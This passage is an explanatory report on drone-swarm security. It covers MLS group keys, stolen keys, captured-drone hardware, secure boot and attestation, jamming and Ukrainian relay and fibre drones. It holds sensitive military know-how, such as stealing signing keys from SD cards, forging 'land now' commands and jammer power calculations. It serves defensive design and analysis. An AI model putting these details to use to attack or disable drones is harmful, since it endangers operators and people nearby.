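1. Each drone prepares a key package, which contains a public key and a credential such as a certificate.
2. One drone creates a group with itself as the only member.
3. To add a drone, a member broadcasts an *add* proposal with the newcomer's key package. It also sends the newcomer a *welcome* message with the public keys in the tree and the secrets it needs to join.
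4. To replace its own keys, a member sends an *update*.
5. To exclude a drone, a member sends a *remove* proposal.
6. Nothing changes until a member sends a *commit*, which puts one or more proposals into effect.

Each commit starts a new epoch, the period during which one group key is valid. The members compute the new epoch's secret E from the new secret s at the top of the tree and a chain secret c left over from the previous epoch:

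E(n+1) = KDF(c(n), s)

A removed drone knows c(n) but not s, while an outsider who learns s still lacks c(n). The members use E to derive a separate key for each message, and the sender also signs each message with its own private key. The signature closes a gap in MAVLink signing, where any drone that holds the shared key can pose as the ground station.

Changing the key takes more encryptions when the tree has blanks. In the example, drone 1 had to leave the keys of 7–8 and 5–8 blank because it doesn't belong to those groups. Choosing their new keys would have given it secrets from outside its own part of the tree, which it might still know after the swarm removed it. Until drone 7 next updates and fills the blanks, each update by drone 1 takes four encryptions instead of three. In the worst case, every shared key is blank and the sender has to encrypt to each drone separately.

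A new swarm is likely to start close to that worst case. If one drone creates the group and adds the other 49, most of the tree has no keys yet, so the first removal would take 48 encryptions. The operators can avoid this by having every drone update once before takeoff, which is worth doing if the radio is slow. With common elliptic-curve keys, each encrypted secret takes about 80 bytes, so at 19.2 kbit/s six take 0.2 seconds to send and 48 take 1.6 seconds. The commit also carries public keys and a signature, which add to both times.

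### What stolen keys reveal

MLS offers both forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but each has conditions that matter for a swarm.

Post-compromise security means that later messages become safe again after a key theft. Suppose a thief copies drone 5's keys and leaves the drone flying. An update by drone 1 doesn't help, because drone 1 encrypts the new secret to keys that the thief has. Either drone 5 must replace its own keys or another member must remove it, and a commit must put the change into effect. The thief must also have lost access by then, because malware still running on drone 5 would copy the new keys. A thief who also copied drone 5's signing key could send an update in its name and lock out the real drone.

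Recovery also applies to only one group at a time. If drone 5 belongs to a group for the whole swarm and another for its sub-swarm, it has to update in both.

Forward secrecy, the protection of earlier messages, depends on drones deleting each message key after use and each epoch's secrets when the epoch ends. The private keys in the tree weaken this protection because a drone keeps its private key until its next update, and that key can decrypt any secret encrypted to it in the meantime. Dietz cites an analysis by Alwen and colleagues that found only weak forward secrecy in TreeKEM for this reason.

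The chain secret normally protects against this weakness, but it can fail if an attacker captures two drones. In the example, the attacker already has drone 8 and its chain secret from before its removal. Suppose they record the swarm's traffic for an hour and then capture drone 7, which hasn't updated its keys. They can use drone 7's private key to decrypt the recorded s3, then combine s3 with drone 8's chain secret to get the group key from just after the removal. From there, they can work forward through the whole hour of traffic. If drone 7 had updated its keys soon after the removal and deleted the old one, the attacker couldn't have decrypted s3. Drones that mostly listen therefore need to update their keys too.

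The term "forward secrecy" can be confusing in older papers on group keys. Phillips and colleagues, for example, use it to mean that a new member can't read messages sent before it joined.

### Computing cost and "key management" mode

Rochford and colleagues timed two MLS programs, OpenMLS and Cisco's MLSpp, with groups of 10 to 100 members. OpenMLS was faster at every operation when MLS also encrypted the messages. It took 1.5 to 2.4 times as long to add a member to a group of 100 as to a group of 10. Theory predicts that the time should about double, because it grows with the logarithm of the group size. MLSpp took up to 8.3 times as long to remove a member from the larger group, which is nearly proportional to the group's size. The protocol doesn't require this, so the cause is probably how MLSpp handles its data.

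All the tests ran on a PC with a modern Intel processor, and the MLS tests didn't simulate a network. The results are useful for comparing the programs, but the times are a poor guide to how fast they would run on a small drone. The tests also didn't measure how long it takes to set up a group.

The larger difference was between two ways of using MLS. In full mode, MLS encrypts and signs every message. In key management mode, it only establishes a shared key and exports it to another program for encryption. For a 1,024-byte message in a group of ten, OpenMLS took 20 times as long in full mode as in key management mode. Key management mode also suits video, which MLS doesn't handle itself. If drones can't deliver key changes for a while, they can keep using the key they have.

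But exporting the key removes the signature from each message. Rochford and colleagues argue that knowing the sender matters less when machines exchange thousands of messages than it does in a chat. That's reasonable for video, but not for commands, because any drone with the exported key could again forge a "land now" from the operators. Forged position reports can be dangerous too if other drones steer by them, as they did in the 2015 swarm. A sensible compromise would be to use the exported key for most traffic and have the ground station sign its commands separately. The exported key also stays the same for a whole epoch, so anyone who steals it can read everything sent since the last change.

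### Tests on a swarm that loses messages

Dietz added MLS to the Naval Postgraduate School's swarm software, using Cisco's program and an earlier draft of the standard. The drones broadcast over Wi-Fi and did not resend lost messages. Each drone sent the others nine encrypted messages a second, while safety traffic with the ground station stayed unencrypted. Drones could join without proving their identity.

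In simulation, joining took at most 58 milliseconds. However, encryption lengthened the messages, increasing each drone's traffic from about 495 to 1,749 bytes a second. Wi-Fi can handle that, but at 14 kbit/s, a single drone would use most of the capacity of a 19.2 kbit/s telemetry radio.

Dietz then had each drone update its keys at regular intervals and counted how many messages the drones could decrypt. The tests with real quadcopters took place on the ground.

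| Test | Drones | Each drone updates | Messages decrypted per second | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10 | Never | 88 | 90 |
| Simulation | 10 | About every 25 seconds | 87 | 90 |
| Simulation | 10 | About every 15 seconds | 75 | 90 |
| Simulation | 10 | About every 5 seconds | 41 | 90 |
| Real drones | 3 | Never | 24 | 27 |
| Real drones | 10 | Never | 60 | 90 |
| Real drones | 3 | About every 25 seconds | 19 | 27 |
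| Real drones | 5 | About every 25 seconds | 11 | 45 |
| Real drones | 12 | About every 25 seconds | 10 | 108 |

These counts include each drone's own nine messages a second, so a drone that decrypted ten or eleven received almost nothing from the others. In the test with 12 drones, only two recorded any data, and the tests with four and seven drones produced none.

The processors could handle the encryption, and the main problem was lost commits. A drone that misses one can't compute the new group key, and because each epoch's secret depends on the one before, it can't follow any later change either. Some failures may have had other causes, since Dietz couldn't always tell a program that crashed from a drone that never joined. The software also ignored error messages that might have let a drone recover. So the tests show what happens to MLS without reliable delivery, and improved software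 could do much better.

A rough calculation shows why larger swarms did worse. Suppose each drone misses 1% of commits at random. After 69 commits, about half of the drones will have missed at least one. Ten drones that each update every 25 seconds take nearly three minutes to make 69 commits. Fifty drones make two commits a second, so they take about 35 seconds.

Updating less often helps, but an attacker can then use each stolen key for longer. Alternatively, one drone can collect everyone's updates and commit them together every 25 seconds. At the same loss rate, half of the drones would then drop out in 29 minutes. But each collected update blanks part of the tree, so the combined commit has to carry nearly 50 encrypted secrets.

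### Two rival keys

A swarm can also split into groups that each have a working key. If drones 1 and 40 send commits at the same moment, the drones that hear drone 1 first move to one new key, and those that hear drone 40 first move to another. Each group then rejects the other's messages because it can't decrypt them, even though every drone is genuine and has followed the rules.

Something like this happened in Dietz's ground test with ten drones. One drone decrypted about 13 messages a second while most decrypted about 62, which Dietz takes as a sign that two drones were using one key and the rest another. The drones weren't sending updates in that test, but the group key also changes whenever a new member joins, and the two drones had probably missed the same commit.

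The split may last longer if a hill or a jammer separates two halves of a swarm. Each half might treat the other as lost and remove it from the group. When the halves reconnect, MLS cannot merge the two groups, so the drones on one side have to join the other group as new members.

If operators send commands using the group key, they lose control of any drone that has dropped out of the group. An attacker might cause this just by jamming a few drones for the second when a commit goes out.

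### Delivering changes in the same order

MLS leaves this problem to what it calls a delivery service, which has to get every commit to every member in the same order. A chat app uses a server for this. A swarm has to find a substitute, and the main options solve different parts of the problem:

| Method | What it solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Send each commit several times | Random losses | Drones out of range, and commits sent at the same time |
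| Use connections that confirm receipt, such as TCP | Losses and reordering between two devices | Order between different senders |
| Give each drone its own time to commit | Commits sent at the same time | Losses, and clocks that disagree |
| Have one station or drone approve every commit | Rival keys | No key changes while it is out of reach |
| Pass a token from drone to drone | Losses and order within a connected group | A split swarm may continue as two groups |
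| Require approval from a majority | Rival keys, even after a split | The smaller part can't change its key |

Repeating a message adds little overhead and can make a large difference. If each drone misses 10% of messages at random, the chance that all 49 others receive a commit sent once is about 0.6%. Sending it three times raises the chance to 95%. But real losses aren't random. In the 2015 flight, almost nothing got through between the drones in the air and those still on the ground, so three attempts would probably have failed as well.

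Drones can also store recent commits and pass them on to any member that has fallen behind. That member must process them in order, and the relaying drone can't alter them undetected. If too many commits are missing, MLS lets the drone add itself back to the group using a current description of the group from another member. The others must then check that its certificate hasn't been revoked, or a captured drone could return the same way.

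*Multi-Device Security Application for Unmanned Surface and Aerial Systems* (2024) describes a test in which confirmed connections avoided much of the trouble. The Naval Postgraduate School used MLS to link a ScanEagle drone, an uncrewed boat and a ground station over a military mesh radio. The boat was real, but the drone was simulated because the team lacked permission to fly it. The first version of the software used TCP, which resends lost data and keeps it in order. The team concluded that MLS was practical for controlling such vehicles, but the test involved too few devices to show that this would work for a large swarm. TCP needs a separate connection to each receiver, so a sender loses the advantage of broadcasting. Messages that arrived out of sequence with a key change could still break a member's connection to the group.

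Dietz suggests making the drones update one after another. This prevents simultaneous commits as long as the clocks agree, but a drone that misses a commit still drops out. It is simpler to have the ground station approve every commit, accepting the first in each epoch and rejecting the rest. If the station is out of reach, the drones can keep using their current key, but they can't remove a captured drone.

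Rochford and colleagues describe a test in which Marstrander ran a protocol called Totem on a small network of low-powered devices without a central station. The drones pass around a token, and only the one holding it may broadcast. The token carries a running message number, so a drone that sees a gap can ask for the missing message. The numbering also gives all connected drones the same message order. In a large swarm, though, each drone waits longer for its turn, and if the drone holding the token disappears, the others have to make a new one.

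If the swarm splits into two groups, each can make its own token and change its own key. A majority rule prevents this. With 50 drones, a commit takes effect only if at least 26 approve it, so at most one group can change the key, and neither can if the split is even. This rule may be too strict for a swarm that is likely to lose contact often, because a small group cut off with a captured drone would have no way to exclude it.

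No method will keep every drone in the group all the time, so operators shouldn't depend on the group key for their most important commands. If the ground station also shares a separate key with each drone, it can still reach one that has dropped out of the group, either to tell it to land or to send it what it needs to rejoin. A swarm of 50 drones needs only 50 extra keys for this.

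## Protecting keys and data in a drone that may be captured

A drone has to carry its keys, so someone who recovers a downed drone may also get the keys. A PX4 drone stores its MAVLink signing key in a 40-byte file on a removable SD card, with 32 bytes for the key and 8 for the timestamp. The drone's operating system lets only the file's owner open it, but anyone with the card can bypass this restriction by reading it on another computer.

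Suppose 50 drones share one key and one of them crashes in a field. Anyone who reads the key from its memory card can sign commands to the other 49 as the ground station. PX4 rejects a new key while a drone is armed, so the operators can't replace the stolen key on the other drones until they have landed and disarmed. Even then, the operators shouldn't send the new key by radio, because MAVLink signing doesn't encrypt the message that contains it. They would have to connect a cable to each of the 49 drones. In the meantime, the thief could use the stolen key to install a different one on any disarmed drone, which would lock the operators out.

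Someone left alone with a parked drone could copy the file from the card and put the card back, and the drone would fly as before. Deleting the file switches signing off, but the operators might notice because messages from the drone would arrive unsigned.

If each drone has its own key, a stolen key compromises only the drone that the thief already has. Digital signatures would be better still, because the card would need to hold only a public key, but MAVLink signing does not support them.

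### What else is on board

| What a captured drone may hold | What a captor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Private key and certificate | Pose as that drone until the others stop accepting the certificate |
| Group and session keys | Read traffic recorded under those keys and send messages to the swarm |
| Mission plan and rally points (alternative places to fly to in an emergency) | Learn where the drone was going and where others may land |
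| Flight logs | Find the take-off point, and perhaps the crew |
| Video and other recordings | See what the operators were interested in |
| Scripts that add functions to the autopilot | Change how the drone behaves when it next starts |
| Autopilot software | Look for flaws that the rest of the swarm shares |
| Debug ports on the circuit board | Replace all the software, along with any checks it contains |

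ArduPilot's *Security* says the files on the autopilot's SD card include logs, rally points, terrain data and scripts. A ground station can also reach these files by radio through MAVLink's file transfer, so ArduPilot recommends signing MAVLink messages as well as physically securing the card. It suggests building scripts into the autopilot software because they are harder to change there. Debug ports may be the most serious item in the table, but PX4 notes that not every vehicle exposes them.

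### Encrypted storage and where its key lives

PX4 can encrypt flight logs so that a captor who has only the drone's memory card can't read them. PX4's *Log Encryption* explains that the drone encrypts each log with a new random key, encrypts that key with the operators' public key, and stores the encrypted key in the same file as the log. The private key needed to decrypt it stays on the ground. If the drone is still switched on, its RAM may contain the key for the current log, but probably not those for earlier ones.

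This function is off by default, and a builder has to compile a special version of PX4 to get it. The encryption code takes up a lot of the flight controller's program memory, which many versions of PX4 already nearly fill, so the builder may have to remove another feature.

The method works because the drone writes its logs but never has to read them. It does have to read its signing key and mission, so it needs a way to decrypt them. Encryption doesn't protect them if the decryption key is on the same card. Keeping that key inside the processor protects them from someone who takes only the card, but not from someone who takes the whole drone and switches it on. The operators could instead send the decryption key each time the drone starts, but a drone that restarted in mid-air couldn't read its mission until they sent the key again.

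Some military aircraft carry a separate encryption module for stored data. Microwaves & RF's *Compact, Lightweight Module Encrypts Sensitive Data* (2023) describes one from Mercury Systems that weighs 0.9 pounds (about 410 grams) and draws up to 7 watts. That is light for a large aircraft, but it is about a sixth of the weight of each drone in the 2015 swarm. Like most encrypted storage, the module protects only inactive data, because a running computer needs the data it is using in readable form.

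### Chips that sign without releasing the key

A secure element is a small chip that stores a private key and uses it internally. The drone's main processor sends the chip data to sign, and the chip returns a signature. No command makes the chip output the key, so copying the SD card or the main processor's memory doesn't reveal it.

The chip may still sign for an attacker. Suppose someone captures drone 17 and runs their own software on its main processor. They start a handshake with drone 32 and pass the record of the exchange to the chip, which signs it as it would for the genuine software. Drone 32 checks the signature and certificate and finds both valid. The designer can make the chip require a password before it signs, but the drone's software has to supply that password, so an attacker who controls the software can find it.

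The secure element still limits the attacker, who needs access to the chip for every new handshake. If they could copy the key, they could pose as drone 17 from many places at once until its certificate expired or the authority revoked it. If they broke in by radio and the operators later remove the malicious software, the attacker can't start any more sessions as drone 17. Sessions that are already open may still be at risk, because their keys are often in the main processor's memory.

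The best-known chip of this type is the trusted platform module (TPM), which is common in ordinary computers. In *Secure Embedded Systems*, Vai, Whelihan and colleagues (2016) considered using it in a small surveillance drone that operators were likely to lose. They judged it slow and lacking in physical protection, because its designers had to keep it cheap and optional for computer makers. They also warned that attackers may exploit flaws in authorised software to take control even when the TPM works properly. Their design at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the drone a separate security processor that manages keys and encrypts data in its own hardware.

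A chip that stores a key permanently may give it up to a well-equipped laboratory, even when switched off. A physical unclonable function (PUF) avoids this by deriving the key from tiny manufacturing differences. In one common type, memory cells settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, mostly in the same pattern each time. The chip corrects the few cells that vary and computes:

key = KDF(corrected pattern)

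Another chip of the same design has a different pattern and so a different key. Vai and colleagues describe an optical PUF for a finished circuit board. The PUF supplies the key that the rest of the drone's security depends on.

With a PUF, a drone that is switched off contains no stored key to read. Once somebody switches it on, the chip derives the same key again, and attackers who control the processor can use that key as they could use one in a secure element. Attacks that predict a PUF's responses are less worrying here than in authentication schemes that send the responses by radio, because here the responses never leave the chip.

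### Secure boot and signed updates

Attackers can misuse a protected key by running their own software, so the drone also needs to control which software starts. PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot* describes how manufacturers can do this. A small program, the bootloader, runs first and contains the manufacturer's public key. It checks a 64-byte signature over the autopilot software and starts that software only if the signature is valid. Otherwise it waits for a new upload by USB.

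The same check prevents someone who reaches the update channel from installing altered software that will run, but it leaves several gaps:

- PX4's example uses a test key that is in its public source code. If a manufacturer forgets to replace it, anyone can sign software that the drone will accept.
- Installing the bootloader requires a debug probe, a tool that connects directly to the processor. A captor with the same tool could presumably install a bootloader that contains a different public key, unless the manufacturer has closed the port.
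- The signature covers the autopilot software but not the SD card, so the signing key in its 40-byte file is no safer than before.
- An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the drone also needs a rule against going back to it.
- A genuine program can have a flaw that lets an attacker take control after it has started.

ArduPilot also offers signed software. According to ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware*, the project keeps its own signing key so that a senior developer can rescue a partner's drones in an emergency. This could help a company that has lost its key, but the company has to rely on ArduPilot to keep the rescue key safe.

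Some devices check signatures only when they receive an update, which protects less than secure boot does. SimpleOTA's *Signed firmware*, a guide for other small devices, points out that someone with physical access can still load different software by USB, and that already compromised software doesn't check itself.

Signed updates can also leave a drone unable to fly. When software consists of several separately signed parts, PX4's development version may report a successful check after the upload even though it has verified only the list of parts. If the autopilot's own signature is wrong, the drone stays in the bootloader after restarting. Anyone who updates 50 drones should therefore check that each one starts, preferably well before the mission.

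### Checking a drone's software from a distance

Secure boot tells the drone whether its software is genuine, but it doesn't tell the ground station. For that the operators need remote attestation, in which a chip on the drone reports what software it started. The chip keeps a running value r, which begins at zero. Before each program starts, the program that ran before it sends the chip a hash of the next one, and the chip computes:

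r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(next program))

Changing any program, or the order in which they start, changes the final value. The ground station sends the drone a fresh random number N, and the chip returns:

answer = (r, signature over r ‖ N)

The station compares r with the value for approved software. The random number prevents the drone from replaying an old answer. With a 16-byte number, a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature, checking 50 drones means transmitting 5,600 bytes, which takes about 2.3 seconds on a 19.2 kbit/s radio.

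A TPM can also use r for sealed storage, decrypting a key only if r is correct. A captor who replaces the software then gets neither an acceptable answer nor the sealed key. This largely solves the problem in the drone 17 example, as long as the attacker has to change the software before it starts.

But r reflects only the software at startup. If an attacker later takes over the genuine program through a flaw in it, r doesn't change, so the chip's responses still pass the check, and the sealed key may already be in memory. Attestation also doesn't verify the drone's surroundings, so a captor could run the unmodified software on a workbench and feed it false sensor readings.

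### Erasing keys after a capture

The most direct defence is to destroy the keys before a captor gets to them. The crew of an aircraft might have time to do this, but a drone is often far outside its operators' view and physical control, as *Cybersecurity for unmanned systems* (Yen, Smigal and colleagues, 2017) points out. The drone therefore has to erase the keys itself, either automatically or when ordered to.

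According to Vai and colleagues, the most popular protection against physical attack is a strong enclosure with sensors that detect when someone opens it. The sensors need power, which is difficult to maintain in equipment left unattended for long periods. A crashed drone with a dead or disconnected battery has the same problem. One remedy is a small separate battery for the sensors. Another is to keep keys only in memory that loses its contents without power, although some memory chips retain data for seconds after the power is cut, or for minutes when very cold.

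General Dynamics Mission Systems' *Approved Data and Comms Protection for Unmanned Systems* advertises remote erasure for military drones, including a function called "Heartbeat Signal Zeroize". The name suggests that the equipment erases its keys when a regular signal stops arriving. The time limit for such a function is hard to choose. With a ten-minute limit, a captor has up to ten minutes to extract the keys, but someone who jams the signal for ten minutes can also make a drone that hasn't been captured erase the keys it needs to recognise its operators.

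Erasure doesn't protect keys or data that a captor has already copied. It also depends on detecting the capture, and a careful attacker will try to avoid setting off the sensors.

### Lincoln Laboratory's encryption module

MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Navy designed an encryption module for drones on the assumption that some would be lost. *A compact end cryptographic unit for tactical unmanned systems* (2019) describes it as an enclosed unit the size of a credit card, with one USB connection for unencrypted data and one for encrypted data. The module generates mission keys on board and destroys them at the end of the mission or if someone compromises the drone.

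The module uses only public algorithms, so a captor who takes it apart learns nothing new about the encryption method, and only the keys need to stay secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) also has secret algorithms for classified information, and a captured device that contained them might reveal how they work.

Making keys on board also removes the need to load classified keys by hand before each flight. According to R&D World's *Joint Communication Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JCAUS) Security/Cyber Module End Cryptographic Unit*, the module distributes keys using certificates, so it presumably keeps a longer-lived private key to prove its identity. That key would need protection even after the mission keys are gone. The split between the module's two USB connections has the same limit as a secure element. An attacker who controls the flight computer can send false data to the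 unencrypted side, and the module will encrypt it like any other data.

In 2019 the module was awaiting NSA certification for information up to Secret level. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Communication Systems* now lists it as certified and able to receive keys by radio, and says it moved to industry for production in 2024.

An earlier US Air Force module called Mini Crypto used a similar approach. Hanscom Air Force Base's *A chip that scrambles* says that the module is about the size of a cracker, generates its own session keys and runs on 400 milliwatts, about a seventeenth of the maximum for Mercury's storage module. Low handling costs are also useful for equipment that may not come back. Unmanned Systems Technology's *U.S. Air Force Viasat Release Cryptographic Module Unmanned Systems* (2017) says that Mini Crypto costs less to handle because the military doesn't class it as a controlled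 cryptographic item.

### Attacks on hardware and evidence from captured drones

In 2023, Gabriel Gonzalez of the security company IOActive published what is probably the best direct test of a drone's hardware defences. He tested the DJI Mavic Pro, a consumer drone with secure boot and signed, encrypted software. By aiming electromagnetic pulses at the processor during an update, he corrupted the memory of the program handling the update. He concluded that an attacker could develop this into a way to run their own code, but he didn't do so himself. The attack requires laboratory equipment and the drone itself, both of which a military captor could have.

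Secure elements can also leak keys that they have no command to release. In 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab recovered a private key from the chip in a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions while it signed. The flaw was in the chip maker's cryptographic software and had gone unnoticed through 14 years and about 80 high-level security evaluations. The test did not involve a drone.

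There is much less public evidence from captured drones. In February 2013, Iranian state television broadcast aerial footage that it said came from the memory of the American RQ-170 captured in 2011. If so, the recordings were unencrypted or Iran decrypted them. The footage doesn't show whether Iran recovered any keys. Rebolo and colleagues assume that a captor can extract every key from a machine in the field. This is realistic for a key on an SD card and may be pessimistic for the best hardware, but it is a sensible basis for designing a swarm.

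### Signals from the Royal Navy's drone boats

All these defences protect keys and software that the designers know about. In August 2026, the Telegraph reported that cameras on the British military's K3 Scout drone boats had been sending signals to China. Kraken made the boats, which had entered service with the Royal Navy in March under a contract worth about £12 million.

The Ministry of Defence confirmed part of this in a statement to the military news site TWZ. *Chinese Components In Royal Navy’s New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns* reports that the ministry found "an issue" with a sub-system during a routine security assessment, but no evidence that anyone had accessed its data or systems or that any of its data had left them. The Telegraph, citing an unnamed defence source, reported more specifically that Chinese-made components in the cameras sent regular "heartbeat" signals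 to an internet address in China.

TWZ notes that both accounts could be true if the ministry doesn't count a heartbeat as its own data. A heartbeat shows that a device is on and connected, but IET's *Chinese spy risk exposed on Royal Navy sea drones, report claims* says it can also carry location information. The boats were due to go to the Persian Gulf with special forces, so their location alone could matter a great deal. Neither account describes anyone sending commands to the boats, so this was a possible leak rather than a takeover.

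Encrypting the operator link wouldn't have prevented the signals, because that protects only the traffic between the operators and the boat, and the cameras were also connected to the internet. Secure boot on the main computer wouldn't have helped either, since a camera runs its own software. The camera supplier had given assurances about security, and Kraken said the cameras complied with US rules that exclude parts from restricted manufacturers.

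Drones have the same weakness. ArduPilot trusts everything connected to the autopilot by default and leaves the builder to secure the whole system. The builder therefore has to test for every signal that leaves the drone, including any from cameras, mobile modems and other parts with their own radios.

According to the Telegraph, the ministry responded by removing all internet connectivity from the cameras. That works well for a camera that only needs to send pictures to the vehicle's own computer. A drone that communicates over a mobile network can't disconnect completely, so its builder would have to block all traffic except to a short list of approved addresses.

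## Keeping control when the link is jammed or cut

Encryption, authentication tags and certificates protect messages that a receiver can decode. A jammer prevents decoding by transmitting on the drone's frequency until the receiver can't tell the ones from the zeros in the operator's signal. It needs no key, because it doesn't read or forge messages. Authentication makes the problem slightly worse, because a tag lengthens every message and adds bits that interference can corrupt.

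Drones are easy to jam and to overhear because radio is a broadcast medium and aerial links often have a clear line of sight (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Physical Layer Communications for Low-Altitude Economy Networking*).

Interference can be plain noise or a signal that resembles the drone's own. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) interviewed a Ukrainian officer who compares a drone's link to an Eminem song. His unit can drown it out with a very powerful speaker, or play another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't follow either. *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026) also describes reactive jammers, which are harder to find because they transmit only once the drone's link is active.

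### How strong a jammer has to be

The drone's receiver picks up the operator and the jammer together, so what matters is how strong each is when it arrives. In free space, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. RF Cafe's *one way radar equation* reproduces the handbook formula for received power, which is equivalent to:

P_r = P_t × G_t × G_r × λ² / (4πR)²

P_t is the transmitter's power and R its distance from the receiver. G_t and G_r are the gains of the two antennas, meaning how strongly each one favours the direction of the other, and λ is the wavelength. Dividing the jammer's received power J by the operator's received power S removes everything they have in common:

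J/S = (P_j × G_j) / (P_s × G_s) × (d_s / d_j)²

P_j and P_s are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the operator, G_j and G_s are the gains of their antennas towards the drone, and d_j and d_s are their distances from it. The formula applies when both use the same frequency and the drone's antenna receives equally well from both directions.

Suppose a 10 W jammer is 1 km from the drone, the operator's 1 W transmitter is 5 km away, and their antennas are equal. The jammer's signal at the drone is then 10 × 5² = 250 times stronger than the operator's. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so this one is 24 dB. If the link has a spreading gain of 30 dB, a protection explained below, and needs 10 dB to decode a message, it tolerates a jammer up to 20 dB stronger than the operator, so it fails in this case.

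The link would work again if the operator moved to within about 3.1 km or raised the power to 2.5 W. But if the jammer then came within 500 metres, an operator still 5 km away would need 10 W.

Signals between antennas near the ground fade faster than in free space, roughly with the fourth power of distance. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022) gives an example in which a jammer radiating 8 W from 4 km away is received about twice as strongly as a 5 W transmitter 3 km away. The transmitter has to come within 2.5 km to match the jammer. The free-space model is usually better for a drone with a clear view of both the jammer and the transmitter.

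If a hill shields the ground station from the jammer, the crew may still receive the drone's video and status reports but be unable to send it commands, even to stop it. JED ranks this one-way link as the second-best result for a jammer, after blocking communication in both directions.

Drones in a swarm are often much closer to one another than to the ground station. With the same 10 W jammer 1 km away, a 1 W signal from a drone 100 metres away arrives ten times as strong as the jamming. The swarm may therefore keep coordinating after its operators have lost contact with it.

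### Spread spectrum, frequency hopping and directional antennas

A spread-spectrum transmitter multiplies each bit by a fast, random-looking sequence of pulses, which spreads the signal over a much wider band. The receiver multiplies the received signal by the same sequence. This returns the operator's signal to its narrow band but spreads the jammer's, so a filter can remove most of the jamming. With 1,000 pulses per bit, about a thousandth of the jammer's power remains, which gives the 30 dB in the example.

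Using more pulses per bit makes a link harder to jam but slower. In a channel 2 MHz wide, a link with 1,000 pulses per bit carries about 2 kbit/s. By 3GPP's figures, that is enough for waypoint commands, which need 0.8 kbit/s, but not for direct steering, which needs 4.8 kbit/s. Video at 720p would need a channel about 4 GHz wide at the same number of pulses per bit. A swarm can send commands over a slow, jam-resistant link and video over a fast one, but under jamming it will probably lose the video first.

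Encryption helps indirectly against jamming. If a cipher and a secret key generate the sequence, a jammer can't copy it. But an attacker who extracts that key from a captured drone can send interference that passes through the filter.

A frequency-hopping radio keeps changing channel in a secret order shared only by the two ends of the link. *Ultra-CAN* (2026) models a drone link with eight channels. A jammer that covers a quarter of them hits 25% of the bursts, and one that sweeps blindly across the channels hits 12.5%. A jammer can hit every burst by covering the whole band, but it must then divide its power among eight channels. In the example above, that would reduce the ratio from 250 to about 31 (15 dB).

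Some jammers follow a frequency-hopping link by listening for each new channel. If the jammer takes four bursts to react and the drone stays on a channel for 16, the jammer can hit 12 of them, but if the drone leaves after four, it hits none. The link in *Ultra-CAN* changes channel between 6,250 and 100,000 times a second, much faster than many ordinary telemetry radios. Fast hopping requires closely matched clocks, and a drone that loses its place in the pattern has to find it again before it can receive anything.

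The drone can also use an antenna that receives better from the operator's direction. RF Essentials' *How do I calculate the effective radiated power required* includes the receiving antenna's gain towards each transmitter in its version of the ratio. If the drone receives the operator 20 dB better than the jammer, the 24 dB in the example falls to 4 dB, and the link works. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026) lists a related method called nulling, in which a drone combines several antennas so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out.

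These antennas add weight and have to adjust as the drone turns. They help little if the jammer is in the same direction as the operator, and a mesh drone needs to receive signals from neighbours on all sides. A directional antenna is easier to put on the ground. One with 10 dB of gain would reduce the ratio to 14 dB and add nothing to the drone's weight, but its narrow beam may not cover a swarm that has spread out.

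### Relays, cables and satellites in Ukraine

A relay drone shortens the distance the last transmission has to cover. With a 1 W relay 500 metres from the drone, the ratio in the example drops from 24 dB to 4 dB.

*'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes how Russia uses relays to reach Kyiv. Mesh radios link ground stations near the front line or the border to a chain of drones. On 29 September 2026, Russia released footage of an attack drone that was still sending video as it struck a business centre, despite the city's jammers. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said a second drone circling at nearly 3 km had relayed the signal. The footage proves only that the drone could send video, but a source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that operators now steer such drones by camera.

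Relays are extra aircraft that the other side can shoot down, and every hop adds delay. The advantage over Kyiv may also have been short-lived. On 2 December, UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quoted Beskrestnov as saying that one "dome" of jamming now protects the city against GPS-guided drones and another against radio-controlled ones. He speaks for the defending side and gave no figures, so it's hard to tell how complete this protection is.

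A fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link. The drone unwinds the cable behind it, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that such drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russian forces also stepped up their use of them in several front-line areas in November.

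*Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) describes reels of fibre on sale in Russia, though the sale of a 100 km reel doesn't show that drones fly that far. The drone has to carry the reel, and it loses its link if the cable snags or breaks. Fifty drones changing places in formation would also tangle their cables, so fibre suits single drones much better than swarms.

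Satellite links can reach a drone far from any ground station, but the company that runs them can block or restrict service. Russia turned to mesh radios after SpaceX blocked its unauthorised Starlink terminals in February 2026. In November, speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's service for governments, affected Ukrainian crews who intercept Russian drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites a report that every mission using the service had failed after three days of the restrictions, which would make them as disruptive as very effective jamming.

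### Commands lost on a working network

A link can also become unreliable without appearing to fail. Sonaglio and colleagues rewrote commands at a base station and also tested what happens when an attacker's device, connected as another customer, competes with a drone for 5G capacity. They ran this test on both their software network and the laboratory's Nokia core. In Nokia's default configuration, the drone, the ground station and the attacker's device could all reach one another.

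The attacker's device sent extra traffic to the drone's link, either directly or by bouncing it off another machine. This traffic was far less than one video stream. The team counted a command as lost if the drone hadn't logged it by the end of the recording. They also sent regular test messages to check the connection.

| Network | Extra traffic | Commands lost | Probes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | Direct | 12 of 210 (5.7%) | 2.0% |
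| Software | Direct | 20 of 126 (15.9%) | 0.1% |
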